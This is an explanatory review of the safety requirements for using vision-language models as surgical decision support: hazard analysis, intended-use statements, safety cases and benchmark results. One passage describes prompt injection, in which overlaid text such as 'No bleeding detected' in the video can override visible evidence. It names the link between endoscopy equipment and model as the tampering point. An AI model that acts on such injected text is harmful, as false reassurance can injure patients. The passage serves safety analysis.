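# Vision-language models for decision support during surgery: what must hold before deployment

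## What surgical decision support with vision-language models is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text together with images or video as input and responds in text. Surgical decision support is software that informs or warns a surgeon during an operation and leaves the action to the surgeon. A VLM used for this purpose processes video of the operation and answers questions about it, such as whether anything is bleeding, or displays a warning unprompted. So far, researchers have tested such systems almost entirely on recorded video.

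The idea depends on keyhole surgery. In open surgery, the surgeon looks directly into the wound. In keyhole surgery on the abdomen (laparoscopy), the surgeon makes a few cuts of about a centimetre, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, and passes a camera through one cut and long instruments through the others. Everyone works from the camera's picture on a monitor. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) reports that the monitor changed teamwork because nurses, who rarely had a direct view in open surgery, now see exactly what the surgeon sees. A computer can receive the same picture, but little else. Touch, sound and the talk in the room also guide surgical decisions, and Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues noted in *Surgical data science* (2021) that operating rooms mostly do not capture them.

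The usual example is removal of the gallbladder, or laparoscopic cholecystectomy, which supplies much of the public video in this field.

### From the endoscope to the screen

The camera is attached to an endoscope, a tube with a lens and a light, which is called a laparoscope when used in the abdomen. A video processor corrects the colour and brightness of the camera's signal and sends ordinary video by cable to the monitor. Some equipment also adds text to the picture, such as gas pressure. For decision support, a second copy of the video goes through a capture device to the model, which runs on a computer near the operating room or in a remote data centre. The model returns its output as text beside the picture, a mark drawn over it, or a sound.

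The amount of data shapes this layout. Modern stereoscopic endoscopes, which film separately for each eye, produce two Full HD streams at 60 frames a second, according to Maier-Hein and colleagues. Uncompressed, each stream is about 3 gigabits a second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 60). A system with a remote model therefore has to compress the video, drop frames or both, which affects small or brief events first.

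Delay matters as much as volume. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, lists what real-time use needs: synchronised video capture, local computing power, a secure and fast network, a low-lag display, and a safe fallback when something fails. Pan also warns against judging speed by the model alone. One polyp-outlining benchmark reported more than 180 frames a second, but the surgeon experiences the whole delay from camera to display. A design that waits for a complete 30-second clip before it queries the model can be half a minute late before any computing starts. The simplest fallback is to have the monitor's video cable bypass the AI computer, so that the surgeon still sees the video if that computer crashes.

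The connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model is also where Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) expect an attacker to tamper with the video (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*).

### How the model turns video into an answer

Suppose the surgeon types "Is there bleeding visible?" and the system attaches the last 30 seconds of video. At 25 frames a second, the clip has 750 frames, but most VLMs take only a sample of them. At one frame a second, the model receives 30 frames and misses any spurt of blood that starts and stops between two of them.

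A component called the vision encoder then cuts each picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers describing its content. In one common design, a picture shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels yields 576 squares, so 30 pictures yield 17,280 lists. Another component converts these lists into the format the model uses for pieces of words, often compressing them in the process. *SurgQ-VLM* (2026), a model for questions about surgical video, adjusts this compression to the question.

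The system converts the typed question in a similar way, and the model processes pictures and words together as one sequence. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has a complete answer, such as "Yes, there is active bleeding near the clip." To sound an alarm, the system needs more software to convert that sentence into a yes or no.

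Unlike a vision-language model, a task-specific model is trained for a single job and produces only a fixed set of outputs. A phase recogniser for gallbladder surgery might produce seven numbers per moment of video, one for each phase of the operation. It can't answer questions about anything else, such as a sponge. The January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes many such models, from EndoNet, which recognised instruments and phases in laparoscopic video, to a platform that recognised instruments across five kinds of operation in several hospitals. It also cautions that a model trained at one hospital may do worse at another.

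VLMs are attractive because they can take on a new question without new training. This matters a lot in surgery, where experts must label video by hand and, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, developers often train on only dozens of cases. An intermediate design represents video and sentences in the same numerical space, so the software can pick the surgical phase whose written description lies closest to the video, without training for that task. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) tests a model named ZEN on both this matching task and typed questions.

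The flexibility has drawbacks. A VLM's wording, and sometimes its conclusion, can change from run to run because many systems pick each piece of text partly at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every experiment three times. A task-specific model with fixed settings normally gives the same numbers for the same frames, and its developer can raise or lower the alarm threshold in a controlled way. A VLM that answers in sentences has no adjustable threshold unless someone builds one.

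Text that appears in the video can mislead a vision-language model. If the video contains the words "No bleeding detected", the vision encoder encodes them along with the tissue behind them, and the model cannot reliably tell the printed claim from visible evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that captures correlations between images and text but gives the model no principled way to resolve conflicts between them. In practice, the model often follows the text. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is one form of prompt injection. A caption can also disrupt a task-specific model, by covering tissue or by looking unlike anything in the training video, but such a model does not ordinarily process the caption as a statement about the patient.

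### The tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose VLMs on eight tasks, using 100 short clips from public collections. Three of the tasks concern objects left in the body (a gauze sponge, a needle, a specimen bag). If those three are counted as one kind, the tasks cover six kinds of job.

| Task | A plain example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Blood wells up at the edge of the picture while the surgeon works in the middle, and a warning appears | Yes or no |
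| Retained objects | Before the surgeon closes the abdomen, a nurse asks whether a sponge is still inside | Yes or no |
| Critical view of safety | The surgeon asks whether the anatomy is clear enough to cut | A score |
| Phase of the operation | The display changes to "clipping and cutting", and the nurse gets the clips ready | One phase from a list |
| Skill | A trainee receives a rating for how gently he or she handled tissue | Poor, acceptable or good |
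| Polyps | During a colonoscopy, the system points out a small growth on the bowel wall | Yes or no |

Not all of these tasks are decision support in the strict sense. Skill ratings are mostly used for training, and a colonoscopy is usually an examination rather than an operation, although the doctor may remove a polyp during it. The tasks also differ in how much video they require. A needle may be clearly visible in a single frame, but judging phase or skill requires seeing how movements unfold.

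The retained-object task shows why the wording of a question matters. The models were asked whether a sponge was visible in the abdomen at the end of the clip, but the nurse wants to know whether there is a sponge in the patient. If one has slipped behind the liver, "no" is the correct answer in the study, but it would be dangerous if the nurse took it to mean that no sponge was left inside.

### The critical view of safety

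The gallbladder sits under the liver and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct. To remove it, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that feeds the gallbladder. Inflammation or unusual anatomy can make the main bile duct look like the cystic duct, and cutting the main duct by mistake causes one of the most serious injuries in this operation.

The critical view of safety (CVS) guards against that mistake. The surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues described it in the 1990s. Before cutting either structure, the surgeon should confirm that:

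1. the triangle between the cystic duct, the liver and the duct that drains the liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue;
2. the lower third of the gallbladder is free from the liver, so that the liver surface behind it shows;
3. two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The surgeon creates this view by careful dissection and may have to turn the gallbladder to see it from both sides. One frame may not show all three criteria.

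Zhang and colleagues asked the models to award 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion, then sorted the totals into good (5 or 6), intermediate (2 to 4) and poor (0 or 1). This is workable for research, but it does not match the surgeon's rule, because a view that earns only half marks on one criterion still counts as good. A developer who wants the system to advise on cutting has to decide whether a total of 5 is enough or whether anything below 6 should count as "not yet".

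### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no system works. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system reports. Specificity is the share of event-free cases in which it stays silent. In symbols,

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) and specificity = TN / (TN + FP),

where TP counts correct alarms, FN missed events, TN correct silences and FP false alarms.

Suppose an hour of surgery is divided into 120 half-minute windows, and bleeding occurs in four of them. A system that warns in three of the four has a sensitivity of 75%. If its specificity is 95%, it also gives about six false alarms in the other 116 windows, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. The missed window may be worse than the false alarms, particularly if the system gives false reassurance by displaying "no bleeding" at that moment.

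Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide low sensitivity. A program that answered "no bleeding" every time would be right in 116 of 120 windows, or 97%, but its sensitivity would be zero.

Reported accuracy can also be just sensitivity or specificity. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every clip used to test for bleeding, polyps and the three retained objects contained the target. The accuracy they report for those tasks is therefore sensitivity, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. For bleeding, they also measured specificity in a follow-up with ten bleeding-free clips.

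### What is in use

Surgeons and endoscopists already use AI on live video, in devices built for narrow recognition or navigation tasks. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised GI Genius, which marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. In July 2026 it authorised Smith+Nephew's TESSA, a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery. TESSA builds a 3D model of the patient's joint from an earlier MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live picture (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). Other products work after the operation. Medtronic's Touch Surgery annotates the recording and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*.

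VLMs have not got this far. Pan calls their surgical applications "predominantly experimental" and finds no demonstrated effect on errors, workload or patient outcomes. Pan's literature search ended in January 2026, but later reviews broadly agree. *Evolving surgical teams*, from May, includes VLM "co-pilots" in its vision of the future. The June review *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* still treats clinical decision-making as a potential use and suggests starting with paperwork and teaching, which carry less risk. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose models that were not approved for clinical use, in versions dating from February 2024 to June 2025.

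It is unclear whether any regulated medical device uses generative AI, the class of AI that produces text or images and includes VLMs, because two accounts from 2026 conflict. In June, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics published *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) about UpDoc, a product whose maker had just announced FDA clearance and described it as using large language models to talk with patients. Innolitics was not certain which clearance the company meant, though the law firm McGuireWoods connected the announcement to a clearance from December 2025. In September, however, MedTech Dive reported a government spokesperson's statement that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none enabled by generative AI.

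FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients can enter their blood sugar by voice or chat, and the software uses a clinician's plan to work out the next insulin instruction. The company did no clinical testing for the application. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always give the same dose. Neither FDA document mentions a language model.

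Both accounts may be right. Innolitics infers that a language model handles UpDoc's conversation while fixed rules set the dose. In a 2024 discussion document, the FDA used the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral. The agency may not consider a conversational front end integral, though it has not publicly given this as its reason. The question does not matter for surgery, because UpDoc calculates insulin doses and processes no surgical video.

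Two later announcements concern medical imaging, but not surgery. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that the FDA cleared software in September that was derived from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted. The software detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays, which shows that a device derived from a foundation model is not necessarily generative. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company release from late November, describes software that drafts radiology reports. The designation speeds up dealings with the FDA but does not permit sale. As far as public announcements show, no company had US authorisation by early December 2026 for a VLM, or any other generative device, that advises surgeons during an operation.

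## State the intended use and rank the hazards

Whether 95% accuracy is good enough for a surgical system depends on what the surgeon will do with the answer. Developers therefore begin with an intended-use statement (UK and EU regulators call it the "intended purpose"), which sets out what the product does, which patients it is for, who uses it and when.

### A statement that someone can test

"The software uses AI to assist the surgeon during keyhole surgery" is a bad intended-use statement because it names no specific task whose performance a trial could measure. *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance from the UK regulator MHRA, treats a stated purpose as probably inappropriate if the company cannot assemble clinical evidence or run a trial to show adequate performance. If a statement does not say which patients the software is for, MHRA assumes the widest possible population,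 and the company needs evidence for all of it.

IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical device regulators, offers a fill-in template. Its blanks cover the medical purpose, condition, patients, users, setting, contraindications, inputs, outputs, and how the output contributes to the final decision. For a system that checks the critical view of safety (CVS), a completed version might read:

> This software is for adults having planned laparoscopic gallbladder removal. It is not for emergency or robot-assisted operations. A surgeon who is qualified to perform the operation alone and has trained on the software uses it in the operating room. The surgeon first assesses the critical view of safety personally, then presses a pedal before clipping the cystic duct or artery. Within two seconds, the software analyses the last 30 seconds of video and displays "visible" or "not confirmed" for each of the view's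 three criteria. The result disappears after ten seconds. The surgeon treats "not confirmed" as a reason to look again and does not treat "visible" as permission to cut. The software displays "cannot assess" if smoke, blood or an instrument hides the anatomy, and it answers no other questions. When a criterion is not met, the software displays "visible" in no more than 2% of cases.

The times and the 2% are placeholders, but a tester could check nearly every sentence by timing the response, filling the picture with smoke, or typing a question about a sponge. The MHRA's example statement, for an invented eye-screening product, is just as specific. It lists the compatible scanners and sets minimums of 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

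The refusal clause matters because a VLM, unlike a task-specific model, will usually try to answer an unexpected question. The MHRA warns that when a company bundles several functions into one product, the evidence has to cover all of them. A product that accepts open questions has no obvious limit on its functions, so the developer has to build in a limit.

A disclaimer is not enough on its own. Under the definitions in van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a manufacturer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a trainee might use the CVS display instead of calling a senior surgeon, or a surgeon might press the pedal after clipping, for reassurance.

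The intended-use statement must also match the evidence. In another MHRA example, a company wants to sell software that helps family doctors find gallbladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its data come from specialists at one centre, using one type of machine, and mostly from women aged 43 to 79. The company loses two years to a new study and has to narrow the age range. A surgical VLM tested only on public video collections would face the same problem. MHRA adds that retrospective data alone are often not enough.

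### Hazard analysis under ISO 14971

With the use fixed, the developer can ask how it might hurt someone. The international standard for this is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971. Its terms are easiest to follow through an example, such as the nurse who asks whether a sponge is still inside the patient:

1. The hazard is a potential source of harm. For software that only informs, it is usually wrong, late or missing information. Here the display reads "no sponge visible" while a sponge lies hidden behind the liver.
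2. In the sequence of events, the nurse takes the message as an all-clear and cuts short the sponge count.
3. This leads to a hazardous situation, in which the patient is exposed to the hazard: the team closes the abdomen with the sponge inside.
4. The harm is the injury itself, here an infection and a second operation.
5. The risk combines the severity of the harm with the probability that it occurs.
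6. A control lowers one or the other. The developer might remove the sponge question altogether, make the software display "continue the count" with every answer, or warn about the problem in the manual.

The standard ranks risk controls in order of preference: safe design, then protective measures, then information for the user. After adding a control, the developer estimates the risk again and checks whether the control has created new risks. An extra confirmation box, for instance, makes the surgeon look away from the patient.

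Many companies plot severity against probability on a chart, with an unacceptable zone in one corner. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, cautions that the chart alone is not the acceptance criterion. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

IMDRF notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the probability of the later events that lead to harm. The developer therefore assumes that the wrong message will appear and estimates how likely it is to hurt someone.

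In June 2026 ISO (2026) published more specific guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, but it does not cover VLMs because it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models are themselves machine learning models and some products use them only as classifiers with a few permitted outputs. The CVS checker described above would be one of these products, so its developer would have to decide whether the guidance applies and justify that decision in the risk file.

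The final draft from ISO (2026) recommends a risk team that includes people who know the clinical workflow, usability and IT security as well as machine learning. It also advises setting a product's acceptance criteria while the developers are still working out the concept, so that test results don't influence the criteria.

### What STPA adds

A list of faulty outputs misses accidents in which the model and the display both work correctly. Suppose the CVS software correctly displays "visible" for all three criteria. The surgeon then regrasps the gallbladder at a different angle and cuts a different structure, relying on the old message still on the screen.

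Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the method grew from the recognition that many accidents happen this way. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) applied the method to surgical robots, where software sends commands to motors. In decision support, the software instead advises a person, who controls the instruments.

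For each action, the analyst asks four questions. Applied to the "visible" message, they give:

- Is it dangerous if the message does not appear? Possibly, if the surgeon takes a blank screen for approval.
- Is it dangerous if the message appears? Yes, if a criterion is not met.
- Is it dangerous if the message comes too early or too late? Yes, if the view has changed in the meantime.
- Is it dangerous if the message stays too long? Yes, as in the accident above, which is why the sample statement removes the result after ten seconds.

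The analyst then works out why each unsafe action might happen and writes a requirement to prevent it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies this method to software that helps clinicians diagnose from medical images, and identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. Some are things the clinician does, such as accepting a diagnosis without checking it (automation bias) or dismissing the software's advice altogether. Hagiwara and colleagues left out failures of the algorithm and have not yet tested their design with users, so their list shows what the method can find but not how often these problems occur.

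STPA doesn't produce probabilities. A developer would use it to find sequences of events and then rank them under ISO 14971.

### Worked example: a wrong verdict on the critical view

Consider the accident that the CVS checker should help to prevent. Inflamed tissue covers the triangle beside the gallbladder, and the main bile duct looks like the cystic duct. The system reports that the CVS is achieved, the surgeon cuts, and the main duct is injured. Something could stop the sequence at each link:

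1. The camera shows an incomplete view. The software could withhold its verdict when the picture is poor. You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, found that VLMs judged camera exposure and instruments blocking the view fairly consistently.
2. The model judges the criteria to be met. This is where the models are weak: the same study found their answers much more variable on the anatomy itself. Its authors split each criterion into small questions written with surgeons and counted "uncertain" as "no". On 791 frames this raised the average score of three models from about 28–31 to 34–37 out of 100. The score (mean average precision) is high when a model ranks frames that meet a criterion above those that don't. The models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been succeeded.
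3. The screen displays the verdict. The developer could remove the dangerous message by design, so that the software displays "not confirmed" or nothing. The training and the manual would then have to make clear that a blank screen is not approval.
4. The surgeon accepts the verdict. A rule that the surgeon and assistant state their own assessment aloud before pressing the pedal would keep the two judgements separate.
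5. The surgeon prepares to cut. An X-ray of the ducts with injected dye (cholangiography) can reveal the mistake. *Four-Year Report of Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Repair* cites studies in which it reduced the number and severity of injuries. If the view can't be achieved, the surgeon can remove only part of the gallbladder, one of the "bailout" strategies that *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* covers.
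6. The duct is cut. Nothing can now prevent the injury, but the team can still recognise it during the operation and call a specialist before bile leaks into the abdomen for days.

At the fourth link, the surgeon is not a fully independent check on the model, because tissue that misleads the model may also mislead the surgeon.

Without AI, major bile duct injuries occur in 0.1% of planned laparoscopic operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, according to the review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Including minor injuries raises the rates to 0.4% and 0.8%. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* cites an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the injury rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

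Published rates of bile duct injury vary with the patients, the definition of injury and the type of surgery. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* includes a UK study that found a rate of 0.09% among 572,223 patients, counting only injuries that needed reconstruction. A New Zealand study in the same paper found 3.28% among 183 patients who had already had stones cleared from the bile duct. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports 0.72% for robot-assisted operations and 0.23% for laparoscopic ones. A developer therefore needs the baseline rate for the patients and procedure named in the intended-use statement.

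The injury is rare, but *Management of multicausal iatrogenic bile duct injuries with biliary fistula* cites mortality of up to 8.8%, and survivors may develop a narrowed duct that complicates treatment and affects their quality of life. Major injuries usually need a drain or stent and then, after some weeks, surgical repair. ISO 14971 leaves the severity scale to the manufacturer. On van Vroonhoven's example scale (minor, major, critical, fatal), this injury would probably count as critical, and sometimes as fatal.

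Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 planned operations the surgeon presses the pedal when the view is incomplete, and the system wrongly reports it as complete in 10% of them. In one-fifth of those 30 cases, a surgeon who would otherwise have kept dissecting goes ahead and cuts. In one-tenth of those six, the structure is the main duct. The result is

300 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 extra injuries per 1,000 operations,

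compared with a baseline of about one major injury. If the developer follows IMDRF and sets the probability of software failure to 1, the figure becomes six. The gap between 0.6 and six is the part of the safety that rests on the model's accuracy alone. A full assessment would also subtract the injuries that correct "not confirmed" messages prevent.

Counting injuries would be a slow way to discover such a problem. A trial would need roughly 57,000 patients in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 1.6 injuries per 1,000, assuming the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. So developers have to measure the earlier steps that can lead to injury, above all how often the system wrongly reports a complete view and how often surgeons act on those reports.

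### Ranking four errors

The same analysis applies to the system's other possible tasks. The ratings below are judgements that a risk team would need to check with surgeons and nurses.

| Error | Severity | Time left to correct it | Can the surgeon see the error unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeding | Minor to fatal, depending on the vessel | Seconds to minutes for an artery, longer for slow bleeding | Usually, if the blood is in the picture |
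| Missed sponge | Major: infection, another operation | Until the team closes the abdomen | Often not, but the nurses' count is a separate check |
| CVS wrongly reported as achieved | Critical, sometimes fatal | Until the cut, perhaps seconds | Only by reassessing anatomy that may also mislead the surgeon |
| False alarm | Usually minor: delay and distraction | Immediately | Usually, by looking; a suspected sponge takes longer to rule out |

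A wrong verdict on the critical view of safety (CVS) ranks first. Missed bleeding can be just as severe, but the surgeon is looking at the same picture and will often notice it. A missed sponge is hard to see, but the nurses' sponge count does not depend on the video, as long as they don't let the software replace the count.

A single accuracy target can't protect against both false reassurance and false alarms. Suppose two CVS systems are each tested on 300 incomplete views and 700 complete ones. System A wrongly approves 5 of the incomplete views and wrongly questions 95 of the complete ones. System B wrongly approves 95 and wrongly questions 5. Both are 90% accurate, but B gives false reassurance 19 times as often.

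Minimizing false reassurance alone doesn't work either. A system that always displayed "not confirmed" would never falsely reassure anyone, but surgeons would soon ignore it. False alarms can also do direct harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied STPA to AI systems, lists among its unsafe actions an incorrect alarm that sways a physician's decision. In surgery, a false warning of bleeding could lead someone to hurriedly place a clip near the bile duct.

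False reassurance and false alarms need separate limits with different denominators. The limit for false reassurance applies to the share of unmet criteria that the system reports as met. The limit for false alarms applies to their number per operation or per hour, since this rate reflects the burden on the team. Both limits cover ordinary video only, and limits for manipulated video need a separate decision.

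### The safety case

By this stage the developer has a statement of use, a ranked list of hazards and a set of limits. A safety case connects them to the evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A reader can follow the argument from the top claim through narrower claims to individual test results, and object at any point.

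AMLAS, from the University of York, builds the part of the argument that concerns the machine learning component. Its six stages would look like this for the CVS checker:

1. Scoping takes the safety requirements of the whole system and assigns some to the model. One might be that the surgeon must not see "visible" for an unmet criterion.
2. The requirements stage turns this into something measurable, such as the 2% limit, judged against a panel of surgeons.
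3. Data management specifies what the video must contain, including inflamed and unusual anatomy, and checks that it does.
4. Model learning records how the developers built the model and why they chose that design.
5. Verification tests the model against the requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment tests it again inside the real system, with the hospital's cameras, cables and delays.

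At the end of each stage, the developers write part of the safety argument, including its assumptions and uncertainties. If a test fails, they may have to return to an earlier stage. This takes considerable paperwork; *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a published safety case for a car's pedestrian-braking system, counts 34 items of evidence in the process.

There may be no published safety case for surgical AI. The nearest clinical example is from intensive care. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS principles to the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The researchers defined four dangerous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and checked 984,269 recorded decision points for them. Clinicians had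 made a dangerous decision at 21,489 of these points (2.2%), and the original system recommended one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained the system with penalties for these decisions, it recommended one at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

The study by Festor and colleagues shows that a hazard list can change how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers used the training data for their count and counted the same four decisions they had penalised. Hospital records may also omit a clinician's good reason for an apparently dangerous choice. Festor and colleagues call the approach necessary but not sufficient.

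The main criticism of AMLAS is that it concentrates on the model. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, and Hagiwara and colleagues rate its treatment of human–AI interaction as "minimal". That is a little harsh, because Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when they assign requirements to the model. But the AMLAS argument depends on those requirements being correct, which has to be shown in the safety case for the wider system. If the hazard analysis overlooked the message that stays on the screen too long, the product could still be dangerous even with a complete AMLAS argument. STPA is one way to fill that gap.

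AMLAS is harder to apply to VLMs because it mainly addresses models trained on labelled examples before deployment, by developers who control the data. A company that builds its CVS checker on another firm's general-purpose VLM may not know what data the model was trained on, and can supply little evidence for the data and learning stages. Its safety case must then rely more on verification, deployment tests and safeguards outside the model.

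## Measure accuracy and speed on surgical video

After setting limits for false reassurance and false alarms, a developer has to find out whether a model can meet them. Published tests show where VLMs are weak, but they can't establish whether a particular product meets those limits. VLMs count and locate instruments fairly well but do much worse on questions about anatomy. Some of their correct answers also depend more on the wording of the question than on the image. The results in this section come from recorded video or still images of ordinary quality, and newer versions have since replaced the commercial models tested.

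### Scores on surgical tasks

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data*, Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center (2025) tested models' vision separately from their surgical knowledge. They used images from 30 bowel operations to create 167,384 questions that need no medical training, such as how many instruments are visible. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as well on these as on similar questions about non-surgical images, but still substantially worse than people.

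Scores fell as the questions required more surgical knowledge. On 1,000 questions about the critical view of safety (CVS), every model did only slightly better than chance. Mayer and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer. Neither extra reasoning nor medical training helped. QvQ, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did worse than two ordinary models from the same family, and medical versions of the small Mini-InternVL models did worse than the general versions.

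In *Systematic evaluation of large vision-language models for surgical artificial intelligence* (2025), Rau and colleagues evaluated 11 VLMs across 17 tasks, from recognising instruments to assessing risk. *Benchmarking Performance, Explainability, and Evaluation Strategies of Vision-Language Models for Surgery* (Cheng, Zhao and Lin, 2025) summarises the study as finding that the models generalised well across tasks but were far less accurate than practical use requires.

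Models from 2025 still had trouble with the CVS. In February 2026, You and colleagues tested three of them with Sum-of-Checks, which splits each criterion into small questions. It scored about four points out of 100 higher than the best other way of prompting the same model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the score improved most on the criterion that two and only two structures enter the gallbladder, rising from 22.9 with a direct question to 33.6. Much of the gain depended on four labelled example frames. Without them, the model averaged 30.5 over the three criteria, compared with 29.7 for a direct question. A more powerful model made little difference, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.0 and GPT-4.1 mini 36.9.

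These figures are average precision, not percentages of correct answers. A random ranking would score roughly the share of frames that meet the criterion, and that share varies between datasets. A developer therefore can't compare a score of 37 with another study's accuracy of 80% and conclude that the other study's model is better.

Training on surgical images helps a lot, at least on tasks that resemble the training data. In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 2.8 million frames from 23 public datasets. They then added about 320,000 worked explanations that identify first the instruments and tissues, then the instruments' actions, and finally the phase of the operation. The table compares the trained model's accuracy on single frames with that of two commercial models from late 2025.

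| Task | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Surg-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of gallbladder removal | 49.7% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| Phase of gastric bypass | 29.0% | 28.7% | 49.9% |
| Instrument, action and target all correct | 6.8% | 8.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage did not carry over equally to every hospital. Surg-R1 recognised the phase in 79.8% of frames in gallbladder video from Strasbourg, but only 57.7% at Renji Hospital in Shanghai. Surgeons in Strasbourg also recorded Cholec80, the public collection used for the first row of the table, so the Strasbourg test may have been less of a change from that collection than it appears.

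*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) may be the hardest published test. The researchers, most of whom work at the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical, took 340 questions from 165 narrated teaching videos and had surgeons check the questions. They cover what is happening, why, what comes next and which safety measure the surgeon is taking, and most have seven possible answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, scored 52.2%. SUREON-VLM, which the team trained on 76,000 similar questions and public surgical data, scored 48.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored 46.8%. These differences were not statistically significant.

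Surgeons scored 64.9% on the same test, significantly more than any model. They scored 96.5% when asked to describe an action but only 35.1% when asked for its purpose. Perez and colleagues attribute the gap to specialist knowledge and to the difficulty of inferring a purpose from a clip. Some of the questions may not have an answer that every competent surgeon would choose. The developer of a CVS checker needs to measure such disagreement before testing the model, because a panel that disagrees on one view in ten can't verify an error limit of 2%.

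### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the video is to remove it, as Perez and colleagues did with SUREON. Without the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 31.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 25.8%, compared with 14.6% for random choice, even though the team had already removed questions that other models could guess from the text. SUREON-VLM fell to 19.1%, so more of its score depended on the video than Gemini's did, although its total score was lower.

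*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed how a question's wording gives away the answer. For example, the question "What action is the bipolar performing?" names the tool. Bipolar forceps seal tissue with an electric current, so "coagulating" is a good guess even without the picture. The researchers wrote a second version of each such question that identifies the tool without naming it, for example with a red box or the phrase "the tool used by the operator's right hand". The picture and the correct answer stay the same.

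They trained five fairly small VLMs on the ordinary questions and tested them on both versions. Overall accuracy dropped by 3.7 to 8.0 percentage points when the names were removed. The drop was much larger for questions about actions. One model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, scored 79.4 with the picture and the name, 72.6 with the name alone, and 29.7 with the picture alone.

Part of the fall to 29.7 may be due to the unfamiliar format, since the model hadn't been trained on questions with red boxes or without names. The score of 72.6 is stronger evidence of a flaw, because a model that does almost as well without the picture can't be getting much from it. CVS questions name no instrument, so SurgCheck has no paired versions of them and can't show how much wording affects the answers.

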